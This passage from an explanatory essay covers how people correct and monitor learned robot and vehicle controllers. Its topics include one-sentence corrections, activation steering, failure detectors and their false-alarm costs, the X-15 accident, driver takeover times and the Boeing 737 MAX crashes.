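*What Can One Sentence Fix?* (Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) describes a method based on much the same idea, with a person supplying the correction. The person watches the robot fail once and writes one sentence about it. A language model converts the sentence into an axis, direction, size and time window. For example, "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds" becomes a downward push between one and two seconds into the next attempt, at 50% to 80% of the largest step the arm can take. The software adds this push to the network's commands without changing its weights.

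The team tried this on a real arm after moving its base, which made it miss objects it could previously pick up. With familiar objects, success rose from 10 out of 30 attempts to 30 out of 30 in each of two set-ups. With a new object, it rose from 2 out of 30 to 24. Each correction took 40 to 80 seconds to write and was used for ten attempts. This is similar to the remedy Tereshkova described, and to turning up the thermostat to compensate for the ovens.

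The correction worked because the arm was wrong by a similar amount every time. The network never succeeded at folding a shirt or stacking boxes, with or without a correction, because it stopped partway through the task. Kwon and colleagues also sorted the failures of two networks on a set of simulated tasks. In only 22% to 23% of the instructions that led to failures, the arm went to the right place but moved too far, not far enough, or too weakly. In most of the others, it went for the wrong object or place, which a push can't fix.

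A correction can also do harm when nothing is wrong. In a simulated task with a microwave, a one-sentence correction fixed 5 of 9 failed runs. But when the team also applied it to the 41 successful runs, 8 of them failed, which raised the total number of failures from 9 to 12. To benefit from the correction, someone would need to know in advance which runs were going to fail.

The simulation totals are harder to interpret. Corrections recovered 65 of 139 failures on familiar tasks and 33 of 328 on unfamiliar ones, but the team didn't check how many failed runs would have succeeded on a simple retry. The results from the real arm are more convincing because the correction ran on every attempt there. However, the researchers wrote all the sentences themselves, and people who know the robot less well might judge the size of a push less accurately. That judgement seems to matter, because GPT-5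 mini, a small AI model, recovered no failures when it wrote corrections from the same videos.

Other researchers let people intervene at other points in the controller. In *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention*, Chan and Kao (2026) feed simple user inputs into the codes that the network uses for its movements, so the person guides the arm while the network handles the detail. Some aircraft similarly let pilots add their own force while the autopilot keeps flying. In the user study in *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026), participants watch a robot fail and offer advice such as "grasp the cup from the top". The system saves the advice in a file of skills and generates a new controller, and it can later generate another for a related task.

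### Steering from inside the network

People can also intervene inside a network without changing its weights. For each input, every layer produces a list of numbers called activations. In activation steering, people add to these numbers or rescale them while the network is running.

Early work tried to change simple qualities of movement, such as the speed of an arm or the height of its hand. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a method that uses one formula to estimate such a quantity from the model's activations and another to adjust the activations so that the quantity falls within a chosen range. If this worked for any quantity a person cared about, operators could adjust the controller's behavior in new ways, but somebody would still have to choose the quantities in advance, and a fault may involve none of them.

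Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboIRS*, tried to improve success itself. For each task, they recorded up to ten successful and ten failed runs and fitted a simple classifier to tell the two apart from the activations. This gave them a direction **v** in the space of activations. They then changed the activations **r** at selected points like this:

**r**<sub>steered</sub> = **r** + *s* × α × (‖**r**‖ / ‖**v**‖) × **v**

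Here *s* is either +1 or −1, and α sets the strength of the push. With α = 0.1, the push is a tenth as large as the activations.

On 15 simulated tasks, the average success rate rose from 44.4% to 66.2%. On a real robot, successes rose from 12 to 22 in 50 attempts at removing a memory module from a motherboard, and from 6 to 16 in 50 attempts at unplugging a USB connector. Lei and colleagues chose simulated tasks that the network already managed some of the time and left out the kinds of change that made it fail almost completely. The method may bring out abilities the network already has, but these tests provide no evidence that it can add new ones.

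The choice of the sign *s* makes this very different from correcting *K*<sub>p</sub>. Anyone can see which sign is right in the satellite's rule, but Lei and colleagues had to find *s* by trial. They settled on −1 for nine of the simulated tasks and +1 for the other six, although one would expect −1, the direction away from failure, because the classifier was trained to recognise failure. They also tried five strengths on each task, with 20 runs for each strength, so the correction needed at least 100 trial runs for each task before it was ready.

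A correction found for one version of a task did not reliably work on another. A direction found for one version of a task with a bowl and a plate raised success on another version from 62% to 86%. But doing the same with a task involving a can of soup reduced success to 46%. The robot had been confusing the soup with butter in one version and with salad dressing in the other.

In *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026) use a filter instead of a push. The filter keeps activation patterns typical of successful runs and weakens those typical of failures. They fitted it to 15 runs per task. With so little data, steering raised success on ten long household tasks in simulation from 43% to 80%, while retraining the network on the same runs lowered it to 40%. However, the team deliberately used a partly trained network so that it would fail often enough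 to study, and a fully trained one would have had less room to improve. On three real tasks, with a network that the team had not trained specially for them, success rose by an average of 40 percentage points.

Steering can also make a controller fail. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, broke the activations down into separate features and changed one at a time. Making one randomly chosen feature 50% stronger caused a simulated arm to lift a bowl about 6 cm higher, an adjustment an operator might want, and the arm still completed the task every time. But switching off one of the features they had ranked as important usually cut the success rate from 96% to almost zero. Features chosen for one task mattered about as much for others, which suggests that the network uses them for many purposes. Only a narrow range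 of settings lay between normal behaviour and collapse, so on a real robot the team kept its changes small to avoid sudden movements that might hurt someone.

Activation steering lets a person supply a number to a learned controller, but engineers cannot yet predict its effects from a program listing, as they could for the numbers Mitchell keyed in on Apollo 14. They have to find the effects through trials instead. That is acceptable for a robot arm, which can drop a can of soup a hundred times. A spacecraft may get only one or two chances at retrofire, so its engineers would have to run the trials in a simulator that reproduces the fault.

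An offset added to the commands is easier to trust, because a person can tell from its units what it will do to the arm. It suits a steady error, such as a base that has moved or a wheel that always turns too slowly, whether the cause is in the hardware or the weights. If the error changes with the situation, the person would have to keep supplying new offsets, which is close to steering by hand.

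## Can a person tell that a learned controller is failing?

A person can correct a robot arm with one sentence partly because they have just watched it miss. Many failures of learned controllers are harder to see. In a silent failure, the controller gives no warning and keeps issuing plausible commands, so nobody looks for a correction until something has visibly gone wrong.

### What hides the failure

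Engineers usually build fault checks into a conventional controller. Soyuz 1's control system blocked retrofire when the ion sensor lost its signal, and Apollo 11's computer raised alarms when it ran out of processing time. But a neural network produces a command for every input, however unfamiliar. InnoCube's network has three outputs, none of which can mean "unsure". There is no error code unless someone adds a separate program to monitor the network.

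The commands can also look reasonable. In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) examined, frame by frame, 500 simulated runs of each of three networks that steer robot arms. The network π<sub>0</sub> typically kept grasping at an object and missing, π<sub>0</sub>-FAST tended to swing the arm about, and OpenVLA often almost stopped. A failed grasp looks much like a good one until the gripper closes. A robot that goes off course sometimes recovers by itself, so someone who sees a fumble can't be sure that the run will fail.

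Afterwards, there is no faulty line of code to find, even if engineers have recorded every number in the network while it ran.

Small differences in movement can also decide whether a network succeeds. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the complete state of a simulated robot and its network at regular intervals, then restarted failed runs from each saved point. When they replayed 61 failures exactly, none recovered. When they added small random changes to the arm's movements, which also slightly changed the camera images, 14 of 66 failures had a point from which the same network would finish the task at least half the time, by a cautious estimate. Watching a network succeed is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed again in what looks like the same situation.

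### Three sources of error

A network can behave erratically when the conditions in use differ from those in training, a difference called distribution shift. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) describes real robots that, when they met unfamiliar situations during tasks with blocks and in a kitchen, moved in rapid jerks that an observer would probably notice.

A network may be working perfectly even when its input is misleading. Before the team corrected InnoCube's gyroscope, a good network would have followed the bad reading smoothly, and the satellite would have appeared on target in its own data.

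A network can also learn the wrong aim. This happened in a mild form on the InnoCube satellite. The team trained its first network before tightening the satellite's safety limits, so the network's aim no longer matched what the operators wanted. They could not have detected the mismatch from its commands before a long turn.

All three faults could leave a satellite pointing the wrong way, but each needs a different response. Adding a constant to the gyroscope reading corrects bad input but not a wrong goal, which requires retraining. For distribution shift, the quickest remedy may be to return the satellite to conditions like those in training or switch to another controller.

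### The X-15 accident

Controllers that change themselves were hard to see inside even before neural networks were used in flight. On 15 November 1967, an X-15 rocket plane broke up over California, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the only aerospace flight accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

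That system, the MH-96, was adaptive, but not a neural network. Engineers wrote the rules it used to adjust three gains, one each for pitch, roll and yaw. The gains had to change because a tail movement that turns an aircraft sharply in thick air has almost no effect at the edge of space.

The MH-96 raised each gain until the controls were about to become unstable, then backed off. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reconstruct the test it used as

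*y* = |*G*(δ)| − *k*

Here δ is the controller's output, *G* is a filter that keeps only oscillations at the frequency where instability would appear, and *k* is the largest acceptable oscillation. The gain went down if *y* was positive and up otherwise.

Pilots generally rated the system at least as highly as the fixed-gain controllers on the other two X-15s. But NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how the gain could go wrong. The gain should have dropped as the aircraft came back into thicker air, but slack in the mechanical linkage delayed this. A large command could also saturate the electronics and mask the small oscillation the system was supposed to detect, and the gain would then rise when it needed to fall. Once the tail surfaces were moving as fast as they could, 26° per second, the oscillation kept itself going. The same surfaces controlled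 pitch and roll, so saturation in one could remove control of the other.

Pilots usually couldn't feel that the gain had drifted. They generally didn't notice failed electronic components either, partly because the changing gain compensated for the failures. The system also cancelled the small shifts in trim that pilots had relied on to tell that the landing gear or flaps had moved. Bainbridge later described this problem, in which good automatic control conceals a developing fault.

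Adams did have some warning. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) reports that an electric motor in a wingtip experiment began arcing a minute after launch and disturbed the aircraft's power for nearly three minutes. Within 21 seconds Adams reported that two malfunction lights had come on. Ground controllers could see noise in all their data but kept telling him he was on course.

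| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:31:07 | The electrical disturbance begins |
| 10:31:28 | Adams reports the computer and instrument malfunction lights |
| 10:31:40 | He starts a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, during which the nose begins to drift to the right |
| 10:33:05 | He switches to direct control of the small steering rockets |
| 10:33:25 | Ground control tells him he is in "real good shape" |
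| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin and enters an upside-down dive |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 begins driving the tail surfaces back and forth at full speed |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft starts to break up |

Investigators have disagreed about how much of this to blame on the MH-96. Dydek and colleagues reproduced the drift and the dive in a simulation by assuming that the electrical fault had cut the effectiveness of one control surface by 80%. They concluded that the adaptive rule could not cope with such a change. But their conclusion depends on that assumption, and their simulated aircraft never came out of the spin, whereas Adams's did.

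Barshi and colleagues attach more importance to the untested experiment, the reassuring ground controllers, and an attitude instrument that displayed different information in two modes. They think Adams was very likely unable to recognise the control problems, and that he forgot to switch off the MH-96 when he took direct control. Switching it off would probably have prevented the final oscillation. To do that, he only needed to realise that the adaptive system was now part of the problem, not to understand its gains, and he had 17 seconds between the start of the oscillation and the break-up. Investigators could plot all three gains afterwards. InnoCube's network has about 11,000 weights, which are fixed in flight, so a plot of them would show no change during a failure.

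### How often drivers notice

Most experiments on silent failures involve cars. *A Bayesian Regression Analysis of the Effects of Alert Presence* points out that many crashes of automated vehicles follow either a silent failure or a transfer of control.

In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) put 48 experienced drivers in a moving simulator with a real car's cabin. Each driver met six hazards that the automation missed, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. The car would hit the hazard unless the driver turned the wheel by more than 10° or pressed the brake. About ten seconds passed between the first visible clue and the collision.

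Drivers did not take over in 32 of the 218 failures in the team's results, or about 15%. Those who did often acted late, with about a second to spare on average. The odds of a takeover were about one-fifteenth as high at night as by day, and about nine times as high when the hazard was in plain view as when something hid it at first.

The true rate on the road could well be worse than 15%. These drivers had practised on one silent failure and then met six more in a single drive. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), the simulated car headed for a motorcycle in every automated trial, and the instructions told participants to intervene if it behaved unsafely. People who expect trouble every few minutes have good reason to keep watching. The 15% is also based on only 218 failures, about a quarter fewer than the 288 that six per driver would produce.

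Wang and colleagues drove the routes in their experiment themselves, recorded them, and played them back as if the car were driving, so participants were not supervising a neural network. Every participant faced the same failures, but the recordings lacked the jerks and loops that can reveal that a network is failing.

Attention also fades during longer drives. Rice University (2019) describes a simulator study in which 60 licensed drivers did not steer or brake. They only had to watch for hazards the automation could not detect: cars that had stopped dangerously at junctions or intruded into their lane. According to Rice Magazine, drivers spotted at most about 88% of the hazards in the first ten minutes, and their accuracy fell by 7 to 21% over 40 minutes. *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* reports another 40-minute experiment, in which detection also fell steeply and reactions slowed.

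One explanation for the fall in accuracy over 40 minutes is complacency, in which people check automation less because it usually works. Pat DeLucia, who co-wrote the Rice study, suggested that people get used to cars doing the driving. Boredom or fatigue would also lower accuracy, so the fall alone can't show which is the cause. The cause matters to designers because a rest might help a tired driver, but an hour of faultless automation could make a rested driver more complacent.

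These participants had nothing else to do, unlike many real drivers. In *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns*, Louw, Kuo and Romano (2019) tested people who were doing another visual task when the automation failed without warning. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, these people responded more slowly and strayed out of their lane more.

### Do explanations help?

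Wang and colleagues tested whether showing drivers what the automation had detected would help them notice what it had missed. They projected information onto the view of the road. One group saw coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, another saw its planned path, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. During a failure, the hazard had no box around it, or the planned path ran through it.

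The boxes raised drivers' situational awareness by 0.6 points, on a questionnaire where scores ranged from 2.3 to 7. The planned path raised trust more, by about 16 points, or 21 with the boxes also shown, on a scale where answers ranged from 0 to 91. But showing both produced less awareness than showing the boxes alone. No display had a statistically significant direct effect on whether drivers took over.

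The displays may still have helped. Drivers with higher awareness took over more often, and a further analysis suggested that the displays helped indirectly by raising awareness. With only 12 drivers in each group, the experiment had a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The increase in trust is more worrying, because it happened during a drive in which the automation repeatedly failed to detect hazards. A missing box is also hard to use as a clue, because the driver has to spot the pedestrian first and then has little need for the display.

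The team left out numerical confidence scores to avoid overloading drivers, so the experiment didn't test whether they would have helped. A confidence score can also be unreliable when it comes from the network that is failing. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a simulated car that hit a pedestrian while a program monitored the uncertainty in the network's scores for the car's possible paths. The uncertainty rose, but not for the three consecutive updates needed to trigger an intervention.

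### Automatic failure detectors

Engineers can leave some of the watching to a run-time monitor, a separate program that checks the controller as it runs. Some monitors measure how unfamiliar the input is. Others detect jerky or inconsistent commands, and others use a small second network to find patterns in the controller's activations that usually precede failure.

A monitor can miss failures, raise false alarms, or give a correct alarm too late. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured all of these for a very simple monitor, which counted how long it had been since the robot's hand last moved more than a centimetre between checks. They tested it on two networks and set it to give false alarms in 5% of successful runs. At the rates they found, 1,000 runs would produce roughly these numbers:

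| | OpenVLA-OFT | π<sub>0.5</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 137 | 114 |
| Failures caught | 121 | 59 |
| Failures missed | 16 | 55 |
| False alarms | 63 | 62 |
| Average time of a correct alarm | Step 133 of 220 | Step 129 of 220 |

With the second network, the monitor missed almost half the failures, and about half its alarms were false. With a safer controller, a larger share of the alarms would be false. If only one run in 1,000 failed, and the monitor detected failures and flagged successful runs at the same rates as with OpenVLA-OFT, only about one alarm in 83 would be real. Someone responding to those alarms would soon have good reason to ignore them.

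False-alarm rates can also change between testing and use. The team set a more sophisticated monitor, based on the network's activations, to the same 5% rate, but it raised false alarms in 26.5% of new successful runs.

Published scores for these detectors are often higher than one would expect from such numbers. Researchers commonly report the chance that a detector will rank a random failure above a random success, so guessing scores 50%. In Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' tests, every failed run lasted until time ran out, so elapsed time alone separated failures from successes perfectly. The monitor that looked for lack of movement scored 98% over whole runs, but 64% when the team used only the early part of each run.

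Ma and colleagues avoided some of this by labelling the moment at which each failure began. They trained their detector on three tasks and tested it on seven others. It ranked failing moments above normal ones 90.5% of the time for π<sub>0</sub>, compared with between 55% and 77% for earlier detectors. For OpenVLA, the better of the detector's two versions scored only 66.5%, and one of the earlier detectors did slightly better. An engineer therefore can't assume that a detector developed for one network will work on another.

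Monitors for driving have similar trade-offs. With a target of 5% false alarms, the monitor in *EvoEye* (2026) warned of collisions an average of 2.3 seconds ahead in one simulated scenario and 2.5 seconds ahead in another. Warnings based on a simple calculation of time to collision came 1.2 and 1.3 seconds ahead. These averages include only the collisions that each monitor detected. *SRP* (2026) uses a stricter measure that counts every missed event as zero seconds of warning, so a monitor can't score well by detecting only the easy cases.

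The *EvoEye* monitor gave these warnings after three positive readings in a row. When the team required ten, the monitor caught 34.7% of the dangerous situations. Waiting for several readings filters out brief false alarms, but the pedestrian collision in *AutoAgent0* happened during such a wait.

In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026), measures of how unusual the scene looked were almost useless for predicting bad driving plans, even though checking for unfamiliar input seems like a natural defence against distribution shift. A monitor trained on examples of bad plans did much better. An odd-looking road can still be easy to drive on, and networks also make mistakes on ordinary roads. For some errors, such as drifting sideways from the right path, a monitor that used only the car's motion, planned path and driving command beat one that used the network's internal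 activations.

Two detectors can cover different faults, but someone must decide whether to act when either one raises an alarm or only when both do. Suppose each catches 80% of failures and gives false alarms in 5% of good runs, independently of the other. Requiring both alarms catches 64% of failures, with false alarms in 0.25% of good runs, while acting on either alarm catches 96%, with false alarms in almost 10%.

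*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a system that raises an alarm only when a check on the input and a check on the commands agree. Its mathematical guarantee limits false alarms in familiar conditions but does not limit missed failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a system that raises an alarm if the robot either moves erratically or stops making progress. This system is not guaranteed to detect failures, and it aims to catch them as they happen rather than predict them.

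### What to do after an alarm

Most of these monitors produce a single score, which gives a person no information about the cause or the remedy. Even the choice between waiting and acting can be difficult, because the right response to the same alarm can depend on the controller. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tried a scripted recovery in which the arm paused, released its grip if necessary, and backed away before the network resumed. With OpenVLA-OFT, this increased the number of failures with a recoverable point from 14 to 33 out of 66. But with a version of the network they had weakened with random disturbances, it reduced the number from 50 to 43 out of 51.

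Acting can also cost more than it saves. The team calculated the highest false-alarm rate at which stopping and restarting a run would pay:

*f* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × *d* × *c* × (*T* − *t*) / *F*

Here *p* is the share of runs that fail, *d* is the share of failures the monitor catches, *c* is the cost of one time step, *T* − *t* is the number of steps saved by stopping early, and *F* is the extra cost of a false alarm. The team measured costs in resets and assumed that a typical successful run cost a tenth of one. For OpenVLA-OFT and the simple monitor, this gives

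*f* = (0.137 / 0.863) × 0.879 × 0.00103 × 87 / 1.24 ≈ 1%

The actual false-alarm rate was 7.25%, so ignoring the monitor would have been better. Even a detector that identified every failure at the first step would be worth using only if it raised false alarms in no more than about 3% of good runs.

This result depends heavily on how much harm a failure does. In these simulations, a failed run wasted time but did no damage. If each failure also caused damage as bad as ten resets, and the alarm came early enough to prevent it, the limit from the same formula would be about 50%. A driver should therefore tolerate many more false alarms than a warehouse robot's supervisor, provided that the driver can respond in time and keeps responding after the first few turn out to be false. In some designs, software rather than a person switches to another controller after an alarm.

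### Is engineered software any clearer?

Engineered software can be just as opaque to its operator as a learned controller. A pilot with 17 seconds left has no time to use even a perfect program listing. By one account, neither the crew of Soyuz TM-5 nor mission control knew that the guidance computer was running old docking software. The software involved in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents was also engineered.

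The difference between a written program and a learned network matters more to the experts who support the operator. Eyles could read Apollo 14's program, but engineers with a failing network have to experiment on a copy of it, and the failure might not appear in the simulator if the simulator differs even slightly from the real craft.

People also don't always need to know why a controller failed before they take over, as Belyayev's takeover on Voskhod 2 showed. A driver heading for a motorcycle can see the danger and brake without knowing why the car failed to detect it. So for many failures on the road, a network's opacity doesn't prevent the driver from intervening.

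Watching for visible signs of failure works less well when the chance to recover passes before anything looks wrong. In the 14 OpenVLA-OFT failures where the network could at some point have recovered by itself, its last chance to do so typically came around step 44 of 220. In runs where the arm later dropped the object, that last chance typically came 34 steps before the drop. Someone who waited to see the object fall would have been too late to rely on the network to finish the attempt. Backing the arm away first usually extended the time available, typically by 40 steps, but the person would have needed to know that this was the right response.

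## Can a person take over in time and then do the job?

A person who notices a failing controller still has to act before the system can no longer be recovered. Reaching that point may take hours or days in orbit, but on a motorway it can take less time than a driver needs to look up and brake.

### The time budget

The recoverable region is the set of states from which a given fallback, human or automatic, can still bring the system to safety. If the system will leave that region after a time *T*, a takeover works only when

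*t*<sub>notice</sub> + *t*<sub>diagnose</sub> + *t*<sub>values</sub> + *t*<sub>act</sub> < *T*

Here *t*<sub>values</sub> is the time spent working out what to enter or how far to steer, and *t*<sub>act</sub> is the time from then until the action takes effect. *T* depends on the fallback as well as the system. A car that is too close to an obstacle to stop may still have room to swerve, so a driver who knows the next lane is clear has a larger recoverable region than one who doesn't.

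For a vehicle approaching a hazard, *Adaptive neuro-fuzzy risk index for safe and interpretable lane-change decisions* uses a simple estimate:

*T* = (*d*<sub>hazard</sub> − *d*<sub>safe</sub>) / *v*

This is the distance to the hazard, minus the smallest safe distance, divided by the speed. Take a car doing 120 km/h, or 33.3 metres per second, with a lorry stopped 150 metres ahead. If the car can brake at 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking, it needs about 69 metres to stop. Without room to swerve, the driver has

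*T* = (150 − 69) / 33.3 ≈ 2.4 seconds

That is slightly too short for an average driver. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, put the average takeover time at 2.72 seconds. A driver who began braking then would be 0.3 seconds late and hit the lorry at about 46 km/h.

If a drone is flying at 20 metres per second towards a wall 15 metres away and can brake at 20 metres per second squared, it needs 10 metres to stop, which leaves a person a quarter of a second to take over. Komarov had hours on Soyuz 1. He fired the engine by hand three hours after the automatic burn failed, when the batteries could last a couple more orbits, so he used about half of the time he had.

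| System | Time available | Time a person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Soyuz 1 after the failed burn | About 6 hours | About 3 hours, including one failed attempt |
| Car at 120 km/h, lorry 150 m ahead | 2.4 seconds | 2.72 seconds on average |
| Drone at 20 m/s, wall 15 m ahead | 0.25 seconds | 0.69 seconds, the fastest average for car drivers in any of the experiments |

Having hours also leaves time to recover from mistakes. Komarov's first attempt to point Soyuz 1 by hand failed, but he could try again on the next orbit. Even when there are hours available, some actions may be urgent. The crew of Soyuz TM-5 had air for almost two days, but Lyakhov had only about a minute left when he stopped the countdown that would have discarded the spacecraft's engine.

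The time available also rules out some kinds of takeover. People took 40 to 80 seconds to write a one-sentence correction for the robot arm that Kwon and colleagues tested, and a car at 120 km/h would travel 1.3 to 2.7 km in that time. Tereshkova's remedy of supplying the right values therefore suits a spacecraft waiting for its next orbit but is too slow for a car on a motorway, where the driver can only brake and steer.

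### How quickly drivers respond

Most research on takeover times concerns cars with level 2 or level 3 automation. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At level 3, the driver may do something else, such as watch a film, but must take over when the car signals.

Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They measured from the car's request, or from the event that made a takeover necessary, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In one of the fastest experiments, people only had to brake when they saw a red stop sign. In the slowest, people had a 60-second countdown and used about a third of it.

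These figures therefore mix how fast people can respond with how fast they choose to. In experiments that compared long and short time budgets, drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average when they had more time. Some presumably used the extra time well, by checking their mirrors or adjusting their seat.

An average also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, and they are the most likely to crash. University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) describes 26 people who took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control at a simulated 70 mph. A car at that speed travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. Nothing urgent was happening, so the slowest person might have been quicker in an emergency.

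The studies generally left out drivers who never responded, which probably made the 2.72-second average too low. But only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car, and that may have made the average too high, because people may react less urgently when a crash can't hurt them. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reports an average of 1.14 seconds across 1,143 recorded takeovers in cars from four manufacturers.

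Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles to find out how much time a car should give its driver to take over. They divide this time budget into the driver's takeover time and a buffer for completing the manoeuvre safely. Among the studies that recommended a budget, takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer 6.00 seconds. A car at 120 km/h travels about 290 metres in those 8.65 seconds.

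The studies behind the six-second figure don't establish it firmly. Eight of the ten recommended at least the longest budget they had tested, and two of those eight had tested only one budget. If a study tests only four and seven seconds and finds seven better, it can't show whether five would be enough or ten would be better. A longer budget isn't always safer, either. Liang and colleagues point out that drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm.

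Some cars give much less notice than any of these recommended amounts. In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested two level 2 cars on a closed track, using sharp bends and stationary obstacles modelled on real crashes. In one of the real crashes, a car took a motorway exit by itself without slowing down, and its driver assistance switched off without warning. The driver reacted only just before hitting the guardrail.

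Neither car in the track tests ever prompted the driver to take over. When a car did warn that it was leaving its lane, the warning came about half a second beforehand, but the drivers needed at least 1.87 seconds to take over the steering and at least 4.12 seconds to take over the braking. The team used only two drivers and briefed them in advance, so other people might well need longer.

### From touching the controls to being in control

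Takeover time is usually measured up to the driver's first push on a pedal or turn of the wheel. In *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 15 people took over a simulated car and steered around an obstacle. They barely steered during the first second, turned the wheel too far between about two and six seconds, and steered steadily only after that. The team identified these stages mainly by comparing a novice, an ordinary driver and a skilled one, so the boundaries are approximate.

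Lane keeping can take much longer to recover. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) studied 37 drivers on a simulated motorway. The automation switched off after six minutes in one condition, and after the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds in the other. In both conditions, drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane.

The six-second and 40-second results are consistent, because the first is for steering around a single obstacle and the second is for how much a car wanders over a minute of ordinary driving. Slight wandering poses little danger on an empty motorway, but it might be dangerous when the driver has to squeeze past roadworks.

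The best evidence from real roads comes from Wang and Zhou (2026), *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*. They collected 16,446 video clips of takeovers by 364 drivers. From these they selected 6,206 in which the car continued in its lane or behind another vehicle, excluding planned turns, lane changes and stops at traffic lights. When drivers braked or steered as part of the takeover, 65.6% of the time they began before the automation switched off.

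Wang and Zhou measured safety by time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases, the car was gaining on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. The typical conflict took 2.1 seconds to resolve, and about a quarter lasted more than five seconds.

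This sounds as if human control usually makes matters worse, but a simple equation shows why it need not. If *s* is the gap, *c* the closing speed and *b* how much harder the car is braking than the vehicle ahead, the time to collision changes at a rate of

−1 + *s* × *b* / *c*²

Suppose a car is 30 metres behind another and gaining on it at 10 metres per second, so the time to collision is 3 seconds. If the driver brakes at 2 metres per second squared while the other car keeps a steady speed, the time to collision initially changes at a rate of −1 + 30 × 2 / 100 = −0.4 seconds per second. It keeps falling at first, even though braking at only 1.7 metres per second squared would avoid a crash. The drop in safety after a takeover is partly due to the ordinary delay before braking takes effect, and most of the drivers had plenty of room.

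Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers and found that the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead in 323 of them. After the driver took over, the time to collision fell below 2 seconds in 40% of those. In about 30%, the car's data on the vehicle ahead was missing, late or inconsistent with the video, though the recordings can't show which part of the car was at fault.

The drivers used openpilot, an open-source driving system, which recorded them while it either controlled the car or logged what the factory system was doing. People who install such equipment may pay more attention than most, so other drivers could do worse.

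### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave pilots of the 737 MAX a way to switch off the function that caused two crashes, but 346 people still died. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere on 10 March 2019.

The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to push its nose up when it met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added software called MCAS to counter this by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. MCAS ran only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted. It could act on a high reading from one of the two sensors that measured the angle of the airflow. On both flights the left sensor read too high, by about 20° on the Lion Air aircraft and 59° on the Ethiopian one.

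MCAS responded to the false reading by pushing the nose down for nine or ten seconds. Pilots could stop or reverse this with switches on their control wheels, but MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches. To end the cycle, they had to move two other switches to "cutout", which disconnected the stabiliser's motor. They then had to adjust the stabiliser by hand.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement, counter it with ordinary control inputs, immediately relieve the extra force on the control column, and follow a memorised procedure. US regulators' guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing relied on them to classify the failure as "major", two steps below "catastrophic".

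Boeing had tested the pilots' response in a simulator, but it simulated only the stabiliser's movement, not the faulty sensor that caused it. In the real flights, that sensor also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a stall. It made the left-hand airspeed and altitude readings disagree with those on the right, and each disagreement set off its own alert. The Ethiopian crew also got a general caution signal. The pilots had to work out which of several emergency procedures came first while pulling back on the control column to raise a nose that kept dropping.

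Three crews faced this failure, including the one that flew the Lion Air aircraft with the bad sensor on its previous trip. That crew countered several nose-down movements before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain moved the switches to cutout, moved them back, saw the problem return almost at once, and moved them to cutout again. The crew then flew to their destination.

The next day's crew did not use the switches. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from running, but then retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The pilots countered these movements but did not fully reverse the last few. Boeing had assumed pilots would respond immediately. This crew had minutes, but the five-second gaps between MCAS activations left them little time to diagnose the fault before they had to make another correction.

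The Ethiopian crew had an advantage because, after the first crash, the US aviation regulator had issued an emergency instruction telling pilots to set the cutout switches to cutout and leave them there. The crew discussed the switches and appear to have used them. But they had not fully reversed MCAS's earlier nose-down movements, so they still had to pull hard to stay level. The flight recorder showed two brief electric adjustments about 32 seconds before impact, which would have been possible only if the switches had been moved out of cutout. Five seconds after those adjustments, MCAS made its final nose-down movement.

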